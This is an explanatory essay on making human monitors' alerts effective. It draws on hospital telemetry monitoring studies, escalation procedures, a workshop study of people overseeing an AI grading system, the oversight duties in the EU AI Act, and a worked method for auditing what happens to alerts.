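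In *Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time*, Segall, Joines and colleagues (2022) simulated dangerous heart rhythms on six units in three hospitals, running 62 tests of the people watching the screens and 128 of the units. Units where an intermediary passed on the message responded faster than those where the watcher contacted the nurse directly, even though the intermediary added a person to the chain. Responses were also faster if the watchers sat on the unit, and slower if nurses felt busier.

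Segall and colleagues acknowledge that, with only six units, the intermediary's effect is hard to separate from other differences between the hospitals. They also didn't measure motivation. An intermediary who always answers might encourage technicians, but might also make them less likely to hear what happened to the patient.

### Second routes and the power to act

A second route for alerts keeps one unresponsive recipient from blocking them, as it did for the Ontario nurses who could call a rapid response team. A University of Toledo (2022) procedure for problems with a patient's heart-trace signal makes such a route part of the technician's job. The technician calls the nurse and, if the problem remains, calls again after 10 minutes, then calls the charge nurse after another 10 and the nursing director after 10 more. The technician also records each call and who took the message.

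With a fixed timetable for escalation, technicians don't have to decide whether to go to someone's superior. But half an hour would be far too long to wait when a patient's heart has stopped, so urgent alerts need a much shorter timetable. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* recommends sending only life-threatening alarms to staff's mobile devices, with timed escalation.

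Technicians at the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital, can call the emergency team themselves. According to *Feasibility and Usability of Patch-based Continuous Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring*, 93% of patients regained circulation when technicians called the team about an impending cardiac arrest. That figure has no comparison group, and the technicians may have called directly in the cases they spotted earliest, which had the best prospects anyway.

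Direct power should help monitors who think the usual recipient won't act, but it could make frightened monitors more reluctant, because a mistake now summons a whole team. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a similar trap for social workers who use predictive algorithms. If they override the system and a tragedy follows, people blame them for ignoring the data, and if they follow it and it discriminates, people blame them for that too. An employer who gives monitors more power therefore also has to protect them when they use it reasonably and turn out to be wrong.

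### Blame, false alarms and rest

Protecting people from blame can lead them to report hazards they had kept to themselves. But it won't help those who think reporting is pointless, and SIOP, a professional society for workplace psychologists, cites some evidence that apathy is a more common reason for silence than fear. Many people have both reasons. In the survey of 39 surgeons, two thirds felt that an incident report "writes up" the person instead of the problem, and about two thirds complained of poor feedback, so at least 12 must have had both complaints.

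The two remedies can also conflict, because a recipient can't easily reply to an anonymous sender. A numbered case that the sender can look up without logging in would solve this.

False alarms are sometimes easy to prevent. About 42% of the notifications from the Cleveland Clinic's monitoring unit concerned problems such as failed leads and interrupted signals. Cleveland Clinic's *A bundled approach to reducing nuisance telemetry alarms* describes a project in which nurses followed a daily checklist and paused monitoring when patients were off telemetry for more than two minutes. The proportion of nuisance alarms was lower in the two months afterwards than in the two months before. This should make the remaining alerts more believable.

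Rest restores a tired monitor's attention, but a monitor whose alerts were ignored learns nothing new about the recipient by resting. Rotation can do more. A newcomer who starts out as optimistic as the monitor in the futility example would send at least 12 alerts before giving up, and might discover that the recipient has improved. But if alerts rise after a rotation, the manager can't tell whether the old monitor was tired or discouraged.

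### What people want from the job of overseeing AI

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied how to make AI oversight motivating as well as accurate. They held four workshops, each with three people who had experience grading in computer science or psychology. The 12 participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each answer. They then discussed the experience and, in a second session, designed a better interface on paper.

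Most participants began by regrading every answer themselves. They found this inefficient, and some felt useless, bored or tired. One participant decided to look for students the AI might have failed unfairly, and then enjoyed the task more than the rest of the group did. All four groups designed ways to sort the answers so that overseers could concentrate on the important ones.

Faas and colleagues interpreted the results using SMART, a theory of work design in which good work is stimulating, allows mastery and autonomy, connects people with others and makes tolerable demands. They suggest that an interface should show what the overseer's interventions achieved, such as how many students passed because of them. This is similar to letting monitors see that someone acted on their alerts, and it might help a person who catches an error only once in a thousand tasks.

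Participants could check the answers however they liked, but without a clear role, this autonomy frustrated some of them. Some groups chose to limit their own power to change grades because it tempted them to redo the AI's work. One group separated finding errors from fixing them. That might make the role clearer, but if someone else does the fixing, the overseer again depends on that person to act.

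The workshops are evidence of what people say they want after a short, unfamiliar task. All the participants were aged 20 to 32, none of their corrections were ignored, and nobody tested whether the paper designs kept anyone motivated. The workshops are more relevant to boredom and confusion about the role than to disengagement after alerts are not acted on.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The article's duties fall mainly on the companies that build the systems, although the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes awareness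 of automation bias as a requirement on overseers. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

These rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 under the act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Organisations should check which deadline now applies to their system.

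Htin objects that laws like the EU AI Act require human oversight without ensuring that people are capable of it. These laws also do little to ensure that anyone listens to the overseers. An overseer who can reverse individual decisions may still have to ask the developer to correct the model, and Article 14 doesn't entitle the overseer to a reply, an explanation or someone else to take the request to.

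Other rules partly fill the gap. An organisation that has reason to think a high-risk system is dangerous must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Under EU whistleblower rules, people who report suspected breaches are entitled to feedback. But an overseer who warns that a lawful system is slowly getting worse could still get no response.

### What recipients can afford

Recipients often get far more alerts than they can investigate. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that the Cleveland Clinic's monitoring unit received orders to monitor 99,048 patients and sent 410,534 notifications to 61 nursing units, about four per patient. Cleveland Clinic's *Raising the alarm on rising CMU notifications* reports that one 36-bed unit later averaged 1,039 notifications a month, or one every 42 minutes.

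Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia found that nurses took seven minutes on average to respond to bedside alarms, but less than one minute if the alarm needed action. A slow average response may therefore reflect good judgement. A rule that nurses must answer every alarm within two minutes could pull them away from the ones that need action.

Even replying to alerts can take time away from investigating them. In the earlier example of 9 true and 50 false alerts a month, the recipient had time to investigate 20 alerts chosen at random and caught about three dangers. Suppose a personal reply takes a quarter as long as an investigation. Replying to all 59 alerts would leave time for only five investigations, which would catch fewer than one danger a month on average.

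If the monitor first raises the reporting threshold and sends 7 true and 10 false alerts, the recipient can reply to all 17 and still investigate nearly 16, catching six or seven dangers. Cutting false alerts should therefore usually come before promising a reply to every alert. Until then, the recipient could give individual reasons for its decisions on serious alerts and send a shared note about common ones, such as "this week's 14 signal losses came from one faulty batch of electrodes". A full investigation takes much more work than a note, and Seferian and colleagues think their scheme may suit only a few problems a year in any one place.

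### Auditing what happens to alerts

An organisation can find out which remedy it needs by tracing its alerts. Each one needs a number, the time the monitor sent it, the time someone opened it, the decision and the reason, any action, and whether the monitor heard about it. Here is an invented result for 200 alerts:

| What happened | Alerts | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opened it | 40 | Try another channel or add a second recipient |
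| Someone opened it but made no decision | 30 | Free up the recipient's time |
| The recipient rejected it and explained why | 50 | Check that the rejections are sound |
| The recipient rejected it without explaining | 30 | Check these too, and send reasons |
| The recipient acted and told the monitor | 20 | Keep doing this |
| The recipient acted without telling the monitor | 30 | Tell the monitor |

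The recipient acted on 50 alerts (25%), but monitors know about only 20 of them (10%). Telling monitors about the other 30 would more than double the rate of action they see, without any new investigations.

The audit also has to check whether rejections were right. Someone independent of both sides could review a random sample of them. If an organisation rejects 1,000 alerts a year and the reviewer finds 2 real dangers in a sample of 50, the best estimate is 40 missed dangers, but the true number could plausibly be from about 5 to 140. Rejected alerts about serious hazards therefore need a larger sample, or a review of every one.

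Recipients who know about the audit may open alerts just to improve their figures, or record an action that fixed nothing, so the auditor should check some of the hazards directly and ask monitors what they believe happened to their last few alerts. Recording how many similar hazards get fixed without an alert would also help the organisation estimate how much alerts affect the chance of a fix.

An audit that starts from alerts will miss hazards that nobody reported. Interruptions at the dispensing machine happened so often that the Los Angeles nurses had stopped thinking of them as something to report. Staff can look for such gaps with a failure mode and effects analysis, in which they go through a process and ask how each step could fail. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes one for the response to telemetry alarms. Private interviews and planted test events can then show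 whether monitors are missing the hazards or keeping quiet about them.

Monitors should see the results of the audit too, since these could give them the credible evidence they need to start reporting again.
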